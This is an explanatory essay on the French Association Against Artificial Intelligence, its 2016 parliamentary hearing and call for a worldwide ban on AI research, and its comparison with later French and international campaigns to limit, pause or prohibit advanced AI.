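# Cédric Sauviat and the French Association Against Artificial Intelligence (AFCIA)

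## The founding of AFCIA in 2015 and its demand for a worldwide ban

The Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (French Association Against Artificial Intelligence, AFCIA) is a lobbying association that filed its statutes on 18 July 2015. It asked for a permanent legal ban on AI research in France and every other country. Its president, Cédric Sauviat, runs a company and trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique, one of France's elite engineering schools. The fullest outside account of AFCIA seems to be one paragraph, with its footnotes, in the Assemblée nationale's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report adopted in March 2017 by OPECST, the French Parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. The report's two rapporteurs, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, met Sauviat and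 thought his case well constructed but his analyses excessive, even unfounded.

AFCIA was founded in a year of public warnings about AI. In January 2015 some 700 people, mostly scientists and company heads, signed an open letter on AI's potential dangers, and more than 5,000 others added their names within a year. In July, for the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, more than a thousand people signed a second letter demanding a ban on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, said that year that machine intelligence would within a few decades be powerful enough to cause problems. The rapporteurs also quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

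AFCIA's statutes date from July 2015, the same month as the letter against killer robots. AFCIA wanted a much broader ban than the letter's signatories, who objected to one use of AI. A researcher could sign the letter and continue working on machine vision, whereas AFCIA wanted AI research itself to stop.

### Statutes, officers and activities

Kananas' *Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (A.F.C.I.A)*, a directory copy of the association's register entry, gives AFCIA's declared purpose as informing people about the dangers of AI and lobbying for the "interdiction légale et définitive" of AI research in France and any other country. It lists the association under the defence of fundamental rights and civic activities, with its seat in Saint-Germain-en-Laye, west of Paris, and the number W783005723. The entry is not evidence of AFCIA's size, since the French law of 1901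 requires only two people to found an association.

Only two of AFCIA's officers are known by name. When the rapporteurs received the association on 24 November 2016, Sauviat came with Marie David, an engineer and publisher who sat on its board. The two later wrote *Intelligence artificielle* together. According to the publisher's note, David had led teams working on big data and AI in banking and insurance, while Sauviat appeared regularly in the media and had campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI. This description of his campaign is milder than the register's entry, which gives AFCIA's aim as a ban, but the note was meant to sell the book.

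AFCIA also ran a website, whose background, the rapporteurs noted, used stills from the films *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*. They called the site "édifiante" ("edifying"), which is a criticism in context. They believed that France was the only country with such an association, and compared it to older French groups hostile to technology, such as the collective Pièces et main-d'œuvre. But AFCIA declared itself against one field of research, and its registered purpose does not criticise technology in general. There seem to be no public membership figures for AFCIA or signs of recent activity.

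AFCIA could appeal to some existing public worry about AI. In a 2016 survey by the polling firm IFOP, reproduced in the Assemblée nationale report, 65% of respondents were concerned about the growing autonomy of machines. But 67% also saw the value of AI for individual and collective well-being, so the survey offers little evidence of support for a total ban.

### The argument

The rapporteurs quote AFCIA twice. In one passage AFCIA judges "illégitime et dangereuse" any scientific research that aims to create entities with "intelligence artificielle suprahumaine", or superhuman AI: AI that exceeds human intellectual ability in general. In the other it holds that the only way to avoid "un avenir funeste pour l'humanité", a disastrous future for humanity, is to obtain a legal ban on AI research on a world scale. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

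1. Research that aims at superhuman AI is illegitimate and dangerous.
2. If nobody stops it, humanity faces a disastrous future.
3. Nothing short of a worldwide legal ban on AI research will stop it.

AFCIA mostly implies the middle step and doesn't say what the disaster would be. Its words could mean extinction, subjection to machines or a slow decline. Neither the quoted passages nor the registered purpose mentions job losses or the erosion of human autonomy, both common complaints about AI, so this evidence doesn't support counting them among AFCIA's founding reasons.

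"Illegitimate" and "dangerous" are separate charges that support different conclusions. An opponent can answer the charge of danger with evidence that the risk is small or manageable. That evidence would not answer someone who believes that no laboratory has the right to create a superior intelligence on everyone else's behalf. But the charge of illegitimacy is a reason to stop only the people who are trying to build superhuman AI.

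AFCIA's boldest claim is that only a worldwide ban would work. To defend it, AFCIA would have to show that every weaker measure fails, including public oversight, a temporary halt and a ban limited to superhuman AI. It does not do so in the quoted passages.

### From superhuman AI to all AI research

AFCIA identifies superhuman AI as the danger, but it calls for a ban on all AI research. This breadth was probably deliberate, because the association's registered purpose is equally broad and does not mention superhuman AI.

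The rapporteurs reprint an inventory of the main AI laboratories attached to the CNRS, France's national research centre. The listed specialities include language processing, data mining, robotics, decision support and aids for disabled people, but not superhuman AI. The headcounts add up to about 295, though the rapporteurs warn that they had not updated them. A ban on research aimed at superhuman AI would have left these people's work largely unaffected, while a ban on all AI research would have stopped their AI work, along with that of Inria (the national computer science institute), the universities and companies.

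If a hospital laboratory trained a program to find tumours on scans, the project would be legal on the narrow reading, where the law forbids only research aimed at superhuman AI. It would stay legal even if the program became better than any radiologist, since beating people at one task does not amount to exceeding human intellectual ability in general. On the wide reading, the project would be illegal from its first day, even if the program turned out to be mediocre.

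AFCIA asked to forbid research, not use, so the hospital could presumably keep a program finished before the ban. It is less clear whether its engineers could retrain that program for a new scanner, since retraining looks much like research. Under the wide reading, the ban would also cover more ambitious work. During OPECST's discussion of the report, the senator Fabienne Keller described a Strasbourg institute, IRCAD, that was developing surgical robots to reproduce the world's best operations. The ban would end that project too if the data processing behind the robots counts as AI.

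Whether a technique counts as AI depends on a definition, and nobody has a good one. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote a report on AI for the French president in 2018, recalled in Regards' *L'IA rend fou* (2026) that his hearings had convinced him AI was extremely difficult to define. He settled for what he called a pseudo-definition, any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for humans. That may be good enough for a policy report, but it would cause problems in a criminal statute. What people think is reserved for humans changes from one decade to the next, so a technique could stop being covered by the ban simply because people had become used to it.

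What could justify the wider ban, then? AFCIA's known texts do not supply the missing premise, so any version of it is a reconstruction. The most natural candidate is that no reliable line separates research on superhuman AI from the rest. One can defend this in at least three ways:

- Methods travel. A better technique for recognising tumours may be a better technique for recognising anything, and a more general system could include it.
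- Aims are easy to hide. If the law forbids only research *aimed* at superhuman AI, a laboratory can describe its aim as something else.
- Researchers might reach superhuman AI without having aimed at it, by improving ordinary systems one step at a time.

Gillot unintentionally gave the first of these some support when she told her OPECST colleagues that AI brings together sciences that blend and reinforce one another, helped by computing power, large amounts of data and ever faster image recognition. If she is right, tumour detection is connected to the rest of the field.

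A law could still draw a line by sorting projects by scale, whatever their aims or subject. The law firm DDG, which analysed a later call to prohibit superintelligence, lists a control on the computing power needed to train the most powerful models among the mechanisms involved. Such a threshold would exempt a small tumour detector but still cover a very large general system. Scale is a rough proxy, and more efficient training methods would make it less reliable over time. But if it works even moderately well, the case for closing every AI laboratory becomes much weaker, leaving a case for closing only a few. I think this is the most vulnerable part of the argument for the wide ban, which holds only if no workable line can be drawn.

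### Why worldwide

AFCIA's known texts also leave out a premise needed to justify making the ban worldwide. One possible premise is that a country that gives up AI research alone is overtaken by the others, and so bears the full disadvantage of abstaining while the work continues abroad. In the Assemblée nationale report, the rapporteurs already warn that French AI research risked falling behind the United States, China and the United Kingdom, even without a ban.

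Another reconstruction of the argument for a worldwide ban does not depend on rivalry between states. If superhuman AI endangers humanity, it endangers the French wherever someone builds it. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory whose AlphaGo program beat a champion at the game of Go in 2016, was based in London, outside the reach of French law. On this reasoning, a national ban would fail to protect the French even if France did not mind losing the AI race.

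If countries that abstain from AI fall behind, every government has a reason to let others abstain first, or to sign a ban and then cheat. A worldwide ban is therefore hard to get for the same reason it is necessary. As far as the report describes it, AFCIA's plan was to lobby the public authorities, with no explanation of how France would then bring along every other country.

A treaty would be the obvious instrument for a worldwide ban, and biology has a partial model. When OPECST met to adopt the report, its president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, pointed to the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty whose Article 13 forbids changes to the human genome that pass to descendants. Le Déaut, who was not speaking for AFCIA, wondered whether it was time to extend agreements of this type. The Oviedo rule does not bind the whole world, and it is much closer to the narrow reading than to the wide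 one, since it prohibits a particular intervention rather than genetics as a field.

### Ban, moratorium, limitation

AFCIA's demand differs from most others in duration as well as breadth. Its registered purpose includes the word "définitive", meaning that it seeks a ban with no end date. A moratorium suspends an activity for a time or until certain conditions are met, and a limitation allows it within bounds.

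The French economist and essayist Jacques Attali called for a moratorium on AI technologies at the end of 2016, to the surprise of de Ganay. The French coalition Hiatus instead demanded "a drastic limitation" of the use of AI, so that human, social and environmental rights come first, in a manifesto that heise online quoted in *France* in February 2025. Such a limitation might well allow the tumour detector, provided that its use respected those rights. The European Union's AI Act is a milder limitation. As DDG explains, it imposes duties of transparency, traceability and risk management on general-purpose systems but contains no general ban on developing "strong" AI.

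A proposal's label does not always match its content. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, which it defines as systems that surpass human intelligence across most cognitive domains. The prohibition would last only until scientific safety and public legitimacy are both established, which makes it a conditional moratorium with no set end date, although the word suggests a ban and DDG reads it as a binding legal interdiction. DDG also observes that the statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, and without a judge the halt could last indefinitely.

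Under the 2025 proposal, though, researchers could in principle resume if they won public consent and showed that their systems were safe. AFCIA's registered purpose contains no such condition, either for superhuman AI or for the program that looks for tumours.

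## Parliament's meeting with Sauviat and its case against a ban, 2017

OPECST, created by a law of 1983, explains science and technology to legislators before they have to decide on them. It cannot choose its own subjects. The AI study began on 29 February 2016, when the Senate's economic affairs committee requested it, and OPECST named de Ganay and Gillot as rapporteurs in May. The 2017 elections forced them to stop in late February, which left little more than six months for the work, so they narrowed the subject and set aside military and medical uses. OPECST adopted their report unanimously on 14 March 2017, and later noted that it was the office's first on AI.

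### What AFCIA told the rapporteurs

The first volume of the report has only a paragraph on AFCIA, but the second contains about ten pages of Assemblée nationale minutes from the hearing of 24 November 2016. They fill several gaps left by the short quotations in the first volume. The minutes summarize the hearing in reported speech, so the wording may not be AFCIA's own, and they do not separate Sauviat's remarks from Marie David's.

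AFCIA's argument started from the idea that intelligence is a product of processing power, whether in a brain or in a chip. It estimated that AI was at the level of a mouse in 2016, would reach the human level in 2025 and would be a thousand times more powerful than a human brain in 2030. It also held that all current AI research was heading towards superhuman AI, "soit délibérément, soit inconsciemment" (deliberately or unconsciously). This last claim connects the danger of superhuman AI to a ban on the whole field, because if it is true, no laboratory deserves an exemption. But the minutes contain no evidence for it, and a program that only looks for tumours is hard to reconcile with it.

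AFCIA thought the problem of keeping AI under human control "insoluble par définition", because nobody can give a system more and more autonomy and still control it. But autonomy doesn't always rule out control, since an employer can let an employee work alone and still dismiss them. The harder question, which a definition can't settle, is whether anything similar would work with a system much cleverer than its owner.

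AFCIA also cited economists who expected machines to take over 30% to 40% of jobs within twenty years, and it doubted that new jobs would appear fast enough. But it said it was founded out of concern for human dignity. It argued that people need to be useful to one another, and that a technology that does everything better makes them superfluous. It compared the belief that AI is the next stage of evolution with the ideologies of Nazism and Stalinism.

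The dignity argument does not depend on predicting a catastrophe or a date, so someone who accepts it would also object to a perfectly obedient AI.

AFCIA wanted regulation to come in gradually and to reach the whole world. It described these measures:

- Companies and laboratories would declare their AI research programmes, and governments would control them as they control nuclear activities.
- States would ban intelligent weapons such as drones and grant immunity to conscientious objectors.
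- AI algorithms would lose intellectual property protection, which would remove much of the commercial motive for developing them.
- The law would cap computing power, for example by forbidding anyone to run an AI more intelligent than a mouse.
- AI research would stop altogether, and so would the supply of AI systems, whether for money or for free.

The last measure goes beyond the association's registered purpose, which mentions only research. It would stop hospitals from buying or downloading a tumour detector. AFCIA conceded that AI would always have some good uses, especially in medicine, but objected that a doctor can explain a diagnosis while the engineers behind a learning program cannot, and that people who believe the machine knows better will stop using their own judgement.

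### The verdict

The rapporteurs dealt with all this in one sentence, calling Sauviat's case well constructed and his analyses excessive or even unfounded. They did not say which analyses. The sentence appears in the first volume of the Assemblée nationale report, in a list of recent events that might seem to highlight AI's risks, just after an item about a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within hours of its launch. The rapporteurs were treating AFCIA mainly as a sign of "un certain climat d'angoisse" in what was supposedly the only country with such an association.

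They put that last claim in the French conditional, which marks it as something they had heard but did not vouch for. It may have come from AFCIA, which told them it was alone in identifying AI as the heart of the problem. One small association is poor evidence of a national mood, and the surveys are better. The government compared the 65% of French respondents who were worried in the IFOP survey with 36% of the British and 22% of Americans. More recently, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reported that only 8% of the French wanted to speed up AI development. So the rapporteurs were probably right about the anxiety, though the surveys don't show whether it was justified.

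AFCIA came up twice when OPECST met to adopt the report. Gillot listed it among the bodies that had recently issued reports on AI, along with the White House and the House of Commons. De Ganay repeated the passage about anxiety but left out the compliment and the criticism. No other member took the matter up. Towards the end, Gillot blamed public resistance to AI largely on mistaken visions of catastrophe "propagées par des ignorants" (spread by ignorant people). She did not name AFCIA, and not everyone who shared its worry was ignorant. At the hearing, AFCIA had cited Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the rapporteurs had met Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

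Attali was harder to dismiss as a fringe figure. The rapporteurs do not record how long he wanted the moratorium he called for in late 2016 to last, or what conditions would end it. He soon sounded calmer. According to Digital Watch's *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017), he told an audience in October 2017 that AI would one day be able to gain consciousness, but that humanity had the means to master the problem. In *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain*, an interview with the University of Geneva's magazine Campus, he called the risks real but overestimated, provided that people could unplug the system at any time. AFCIA would have rejected that condition because it thought lasting control was impossible.

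### Was superhuman AI near?

The rapporteurs wrote that it made no sense to deny the possibility of "strong AI", their term for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. But they argued that nobody could prove scientifically when it would arrive, and that the idea of a short-term threat was "pur fantasme" (pure fantasy).

These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can know the date, nobody can know that it is far off. The rapporteurs had also heard from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, that strong AI might come sooner than expected. They gave more weight to researchers such as Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who thought many disaster scenarios came from people unaware of the field's current limits.

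AFCIA's timetable deserved scepticism. A thousandfold gain in computing power in five years means a doubling every six months, far faster than the doubling roughly every two years known as Moore's law (though a developer can also buy more chips). A machine with the computing power of a brain also would not automatically have a brain's abilities. The rapporteurs cited an estimate that simulating a human brain would take a billion billion operations a second, which supercomputers would struggle to reach before 2020. But they also reported a warning from Steve Furber, a Manchester computer engineer, that neuroscientists still didn't know which biological details mattered.

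The rapporteurs also cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program could simulate a mind without having one. This is a serious objection to AFCIA's claims about machine consciousness, but a much weaker one to claims about danger, which depend on what a system can do. AFCIA had argued at the hearing that even if the brain is more than a calculator, an intelligence whose workings escape us is still a concrete danger.

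The judgement on timing now looks wrong. The rapporteurs stressed that AlphaGo, perhaps the best Go player of all time, could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner can. General AI models now do both. The tone in Parliament has changed too. In OPECST's *Où va l’IA ?* (2026), the record of a hearing that April, the office's president spoke of extraordinary and sometimes dizzying advances. AFCIA's forecast of human-level AI by 2025 now looks more accurate than the description of it as "pure fantasy", even if the mouse was a poor starting point. This does not establish that a ban was right, because AFCIA could have been roughly correct about the speed of progress and still wrong about whether people can control AI or whether a ban would have worked.

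### Precaution

The rapporteurs refused to make what they called extensive use of the precautionary principle, which holds that possible serious harm can justify preventive measures before the harm is scientifically certain. They thought that limiting AI research in advance would go against the scientific spirit, and elsewhere they called such use of the principle "stérilisante" (sterilizing).

The precautionary principle exists for cases of uncertainty, so uncertainty about timing does not by itself make precaution premature. If superhuman AI might be ten years away or fifty, nobody can count on having time to prepare later. AFCIA used nuclear weapons as an example. The first bombs fell in 1945, and by its account people discovered the effects on human tissue only in the 1960s, the electromagnetic pulse in 1970 and nuclear winter in 1980. The dates are rough, and doctors knew well before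 1945 that radiation damages tissue, but some of the worst effects did come as a surprise. The example also supports the rapporteurs' case against a ban, because governments responded to nuclear technology mostly with controls and did not abolish the research.

The rapporteurs had a stronger argument about AI's benefits. They expected it to bring intelligent prostheses, programs that describe images to people with poor sight, and help for isolated old people in the countryside. A total ban would give all of that up because of a danger whose size nobody could estimate. A duty to declare research programmes would not have this effect, though it would require some paperwork from laboratories and perhaps reduce their secrecy. The rapporteurs did not discuss AFCIA's measures one by one, so their objection to extensive precaution largely fails to address the less burdensome ones.

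The rapporteurs' second proposal called for "red buttons" to shut systems down, logs similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, and a charter that might propose a ban on killer robots, although they thought arms treaties were a better place for that. They admitted that it might not be possible to make AI as safe and transparent as they wanted, and that an abrupt shutdown could do harm. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, told them that by the time anyone needs the red button, it is already too late. The rapporteurs still believed that people could anticipate and control AI's risks, while AFCIA believed the opposite. No systems more capable than people existed, so neither side had much evidence about them.

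### Competition and Proposal 1

Proposal 1 of the report advises against overly strict legal constraints on AI research and recommends that any constraints preferably be European or international rather than national. The Assemblée nationale's four-page summary lists it first among fifteen recommendations and does not mention AFCIA. The rapporteurs' reasons were mainly economic. They argued that strict rules would raise the cost of bringing products to market, and that France, with its strong mathematicians and some 240 AI start-ups, risked excluding itself from international competition. However, they wanted their proposals debated again as the science advanced.

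On the day they met Sauviat, they had also heard from Max Dauchet, who chaired a commission on the ethics of digital research. He thought France's public debate on nanotechnology had gone badly. He told them that France's share of the world's scientific publications in the field had fallen from 6% in 2007 to 4% in 2016, while China's had risen from 11% to 47% in eight years. He concluded that fear must not paralyse research, but his figures don't show that it had. China's rise cut the combined share of all other countries from 89% to 53%, a drop of about 40%, and France's share fell by slightly less, about a third.

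Even with better evidence, the competition argument would apply only to a ban limited to France or Europe. If every country stopped at once, France would lose the benefits of AI but would not fall behind other countries. AFCIA itself told the rapporteurs that a purely national approach would only weaken the French economy a little more, and it planned to translate its arguments into English, Chinese and German.

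A worldwide ban faces the other objection, that governments might refuse to sign it or cheat. AFCIA's own account of the AI race makes agreement look unlikely. It said that states wanted AI for power and that military applications were the main driver of research, with DARPA, the American defence research agency, spending considerable sums. De Ganay told OPECST that China's AI-related projects were worth 100 billion yuan over three years.

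Cheating would also be hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, but much AI research needs only people and computers, and anyone can copy the code. Of AFCIA's measures, the cap on computing power is probably the easiest to check, because large computing centres are difficult to hide. Inspectors could not apply the threshold AFCIA suggested, the intelligence of a mouse, because they have no way to measure it. AlphaGo, for example, mastered Go but could not recognise a cat, which a mouse must do to survive. Abolishing intellectual property might backfire, because it would discourage companies but not armies, which do not depend on patents and would gain free access to whatever the companies had already worked out.

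When OPECST adopted the report, Le Déaut asked whether UNESCO should supervise AI internationally. The rapporteurs did not take up the suggestion. De Ganay answered that several of their proposals already had a European scope, and Gillot complained that the officials they had met in Brussels knew less about the subject than they did. In a study of generative AI that Parliament requested in 2023, OPECST analysed about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, but governments had not yet settled on one.

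## The book "La nouvelle barbarie" and later campaigns against AI

In 2019, two years after the OPECST report, Éditions du Rocher published Marie David and Cédric Sauviat's *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism"). The title is as fierce as anything in AFCIA's founding texts. But while AFCIA had warned of a superhuman AI that did not exist yet, the book starts from geolocation, automatic email replies and shopping suggestions, which its readers already used.

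The publisher's promotional summary outlines the argument of "La nouvelle barbarie" but leaves out the evidence. David and Sauviat deny that AI is ordinary technical progress, because they think it carries a philosophy that treats humans and machines as equivalent. This makes it possible to imagine "une pensée sans sujet" (thought without a thinker). They say AI also imitates people, and so challenges and sometimes beats them in justice, medicine and the organisation of work. They fear that people will become passive, that human relations will break down and that democracy will lose its foundations. In return, people get efficient and sometimes useful services that mainly enrich the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon). David and Sauviat insist that none of this is inevitable.

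The summary doesn't define "barbarism". The word most likely refers to a society that treats people as machines and loses the habits that depend on treating them as more than that, such as judging a case or caring for a patient. It is unlikely to mean backwardness, since the authors grant that AI works well. "New" would also fit, because this barbarism comes as a convenience that technology companies offer "pour notre bien" (for our own good).

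The attack on the idea that humans and machines are equivalent seems to conflict with AFCIA's 2016 forecast to the rapporteurs, which placed AI, mice and humans on a single scale. The two positions are compatible if intelligence means only the ability to solve problems and a person is more than that. A machine could then solve problems better than people without being their equivalent, and the mistake would be to value people only for what machines can also do. AFCIA's argument about dignity already suggested this view.

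It is less clear that the technology itself contains a philosophy, since an engineer can build a program that reads scans without holding any view of the human mind. The worry about passivity is more practical, but the benefits of relying on a program can be large. In a 2026 newsletter, CeSIA relayed a result from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, whose model picked out 73% of pancreatic cancers on scans that specialist radiologists had judged normal. The figure does not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal with a rare cancer. Still, a radiologist may save lives by deferring to such a program, even if doing so makes them more passive. The Mayo Clinic is also not one of the GAFA, and neither are Anthropic and OpenAI, the AI companies whose enormous valuations CeSIA reported in the same newsletter, though the rise of these two companies hardly weakens the complaint about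 concentrated wealth.

The summary of "La nouvelle barbarie" doesn't mention a ban and presents Sauviat as a campaigner for debate. David and Sauviat may still have wanted a ban, since a publisher might prefer to keep it off the cover. But a ban on research isn't the obvious remedy for the harms they describe. If software makes judges passive, a government can keep it out of the courts, whereas closing the laboratories would leave the installed software running. Rules for courtrooms would not, however, stop anyone from building superhuman AI. The measures AFCIA listed in 2016 covered both problems, because they would have ended the supply of AI systems as well as the research. Later campaigns have mostly concentrated on one problem or the other, and there is no sign that any of them took its arguments from AFCIA or the book.

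### Hiatus and limits on use

Hiatus, a coalition of French associations and unions, launched on 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. The first 22 signatories of its manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, include officers of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the anti-globalisation group Attac, as well as representatives of magistrates', lawyers' and teachers' unions.

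Parts of the manifesto resemble David and Sauviat's book. Hiatus objects that AI deskills workers, strengthens managers' control over them, and takes over functions in health and education with consequences that nobody can yet assess. Its signatories also object to harms that do not appear in the summary of the book, including mining, data centres' use of water and energy, and the exploitation of workers in the global South. They do not mention superhuman AI.

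The coalition wants AI put under democratic control and its uses drastically limited, though it leaves open whether some applications serve the general interest. The manifesto does not list the uses that should end or specify who would choose them. According to heise online, Hiatus planned to turn the manifesto into concrete policy through joint actions in the following months.

One country can limit uses of AI on its own, which is a large practical advantage over AFCIA's ban. If a French welfare office stops using an algorithm that discriminates against claimants, the claimants benefit whatever China does. Hiatus also answers the fear of falling behind, which had concerned OPECST in 2017. The coalition thinks Europe has probably lost the AI race already, so there is no point in sacrificing rights to win it. This argument is insufficient, because a country can gain from using a technology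 even if it will never lead in it.

### Superintelligence and the pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, raised AFCIA's original worry on a much larger scale. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

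*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the Statement's first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. At one count the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. De Ganay and Gillot had treated AFCIA as a symptom of French anxiety, an explanation that would not fit this list of signatories well.

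The Future of Life Institute's reasons for the prohibition range from economic obsolescence and loss of dignity to human extinction, so they overlap with both AFCIA's founding fear and the book's arguments. But the institute also expects AI tools to bring great benefits to health, and the prohibition would not apply to a tumour detector.

Supporters and commentators disagree about how drastic the demand is. In DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025), the lawyer Vincent Fauchoux reads it as a global freeze, stronger than the six-month pause the institute requested in 2023. The Decoder reported that Stuart Russell, the textbook author whom AFCIA had cited at its hearing, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

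Russell's description fits the first condition better than the second. Even a perfectly safe superintelligence could make people superfluous, so proof of safety would not answer AFCIA's dignity argument. Under the Statement, though, people who accept that argument could keep opposing superintelligence and try to persuade the public to withhold consent.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute also presented a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which is closer to the book. It warns against replacing humans in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Unlike David and Sauviat, its supporters put much of their hope in better AI, which they expect to amplify human potential.

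Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body that would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Because it restricts research, this plan is closer to AFCIA's position than the Statement is. Scher also admitted that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI, which could be used to defend AFCIA's wider ban.

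Pause IA, the French counterpart of the international PauseAI movement, bases its plan for a pause on hardware. Its *La faisabilité d'une pause* explains that the chips used to train large models depend on a few companies: ASML makes the lithography machines, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips and Nvidia designs the most powerful ones. Governments could track these chips as they track the components of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count chips, unlike the limit AFCIA had suggested, the intelligence of a mouse.

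Pause IA also lists treaties that limited other technologies. It reports that the Montreal Protocol has helped cut emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99% since 1986. The example is encouraging, but manufacturers could sell substitutes for those substances, while a company that wants the most capable AI has no obvious substitute. The list also includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined and then violated with a large secret programme.

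AFCIA had always insisted on a worldwide ban. Pause IA thought that a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, might be enough at first, because China seemed far behind. Chinese developers are now only months behind, so a pause in California would gain little time. PauseAI's more recent position is closer to AFCIA's on this point. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, calls for a binding treaty with verification and accepts that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

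Da Rui and Fournes also conclude that good arguments fail in parliaments because politicians need to see voters who care. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, for example, the European Parliament member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the organisers but asked for more public support. PauseAI is trying to organise such voters, although its largest protest drew only 300 people. AFCIA had the same problem, since it had no visible membership. But de Ganay and Gillot also disagreed with AFCIA, so visible supporters might not have changed their report.

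PauseAI distances itself from general anti-AI sentiment, partly because da Rui and Fournes fear that such sentiment could contribute to violence. Nothing links AFCIA to violence, but an association "against artificial intelligence" would be an awkward ally for a movement that opposes only the most advanced systems.

A milder plan appeared in July 2026. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, its supporters want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that the development of superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The main demands to stop or restrict AI compare as follows:

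| Campaign or proposal | What it would stop | Where | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFCIA (2015) | All AI research | France and every other country | Permanently |
| Hiatus (2025) | Many uses of AI, without a list | Not specified; the manifesto criticises French and EU policy | No end date |
| Future of Life Institute's Statement (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Not specified; DDG reads it as global | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
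| PauseAI, as da Rui and Fournes describe it | Development of advanced general-purpose AI | Worldwide, through a treaty | Until people know how to keep superintelligent systems safe and under control |
| Scher and colleagues | Dangerous advances in AI capabilities | Countries in an international agreement | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risks |

### Is "AI" the right target?

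Two days after Hiatus launched, the French computer engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer criticised its manifesto in *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* (2025). He generally agreed with the member organisations but thought they had given AI too large a role. He called "AI" mainly a marketing term with no precise definition, and argued that many of the harms in the manifesto come from digital technology in general. For example, Hiatus connects AI with austerity in public services, but Bortzmeyer answered that the damage to those services began well before the current enthusiasm for AI, often through the move to online procedures, citing the French website for residence permit applications. He also noticed that Hiatus and AI enthusiasts both assume that AI marks a sharp break with what came before.

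This objection is more damaging to the book than to Hiatus. David and Sauviat's central claim is that AI is unlike other technologies, yet the first example in the publisher's summary is geolocation, which can work without AI. The residence permit website also shows that a computer system can damage relations between people and the state without imitating anyone. David and Sauviat have a partial reply, since an online form does not replace a judge's reasoning as a program recommending a sentence might. If imitation is what makes AI different, they could drop the geolocation example and keep most of their argument.

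The lack of a definition is more serious for a legal ban, because researchers need to know which projects could get them prosecuted. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids having to define AI in general, but nobody can confirm that a system outperforms all humans at nearly everything until it exists, and by then the prohibition has failed. Limits on chips and training runs are less precise, but officials can apply them before such a system is built.

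Bortzmeyer also doubted that recent language models had fundamentally changed the questions people already asked about computers. That part of his argument is now less convincing, because a developer has had to consider whether a model was too capable to release, a question that never arose with the residence permit website. In 2026 CeSIA reported that Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of its cybersecurity abilities. In work with Mozilla, the model had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

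### What the French survey measured

In an OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, published in May 2026, 42% of French respondents wanted either to slow AI development sharply or to pause it temporarily. The published figure combines the two answers, so the share who wanted a pause could be much smaller. CeSIA did not give the sample size or fieldwork dates, and it campaigns for AI safety, so the choice of questions matters. Pause IA puts public support for a pause at nearly 70% but does not identify the polls behind that figure.

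Nearly eight in ten respondents favoured treaties banning any use or capability of AI that endangers people's lives or basic rights. Supporting such treaties does not mean wanting to end AI research. Someone could want a treaty against AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, which worried 78% of respondents, and still want hospitals to develop AI that detects tumours. The question was also hard to say no to, because its wording described what would be banned as a threat to life or rights.

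The question went beyond limits on use, because a ban on a capability could stop some research before anyone used the result. Seventy-five percent of respondents feared losing control of certain AI systems, a fear close to AFCIA's own. While 62% wanted safety, rights and ethics to come first in AI and 21% preferred performance and innovation, both answers apply only if AI continues. CeSIA's published results do not cover a permanent end to AI research, so it is unknown how many French people would support AFCIA's original demand.
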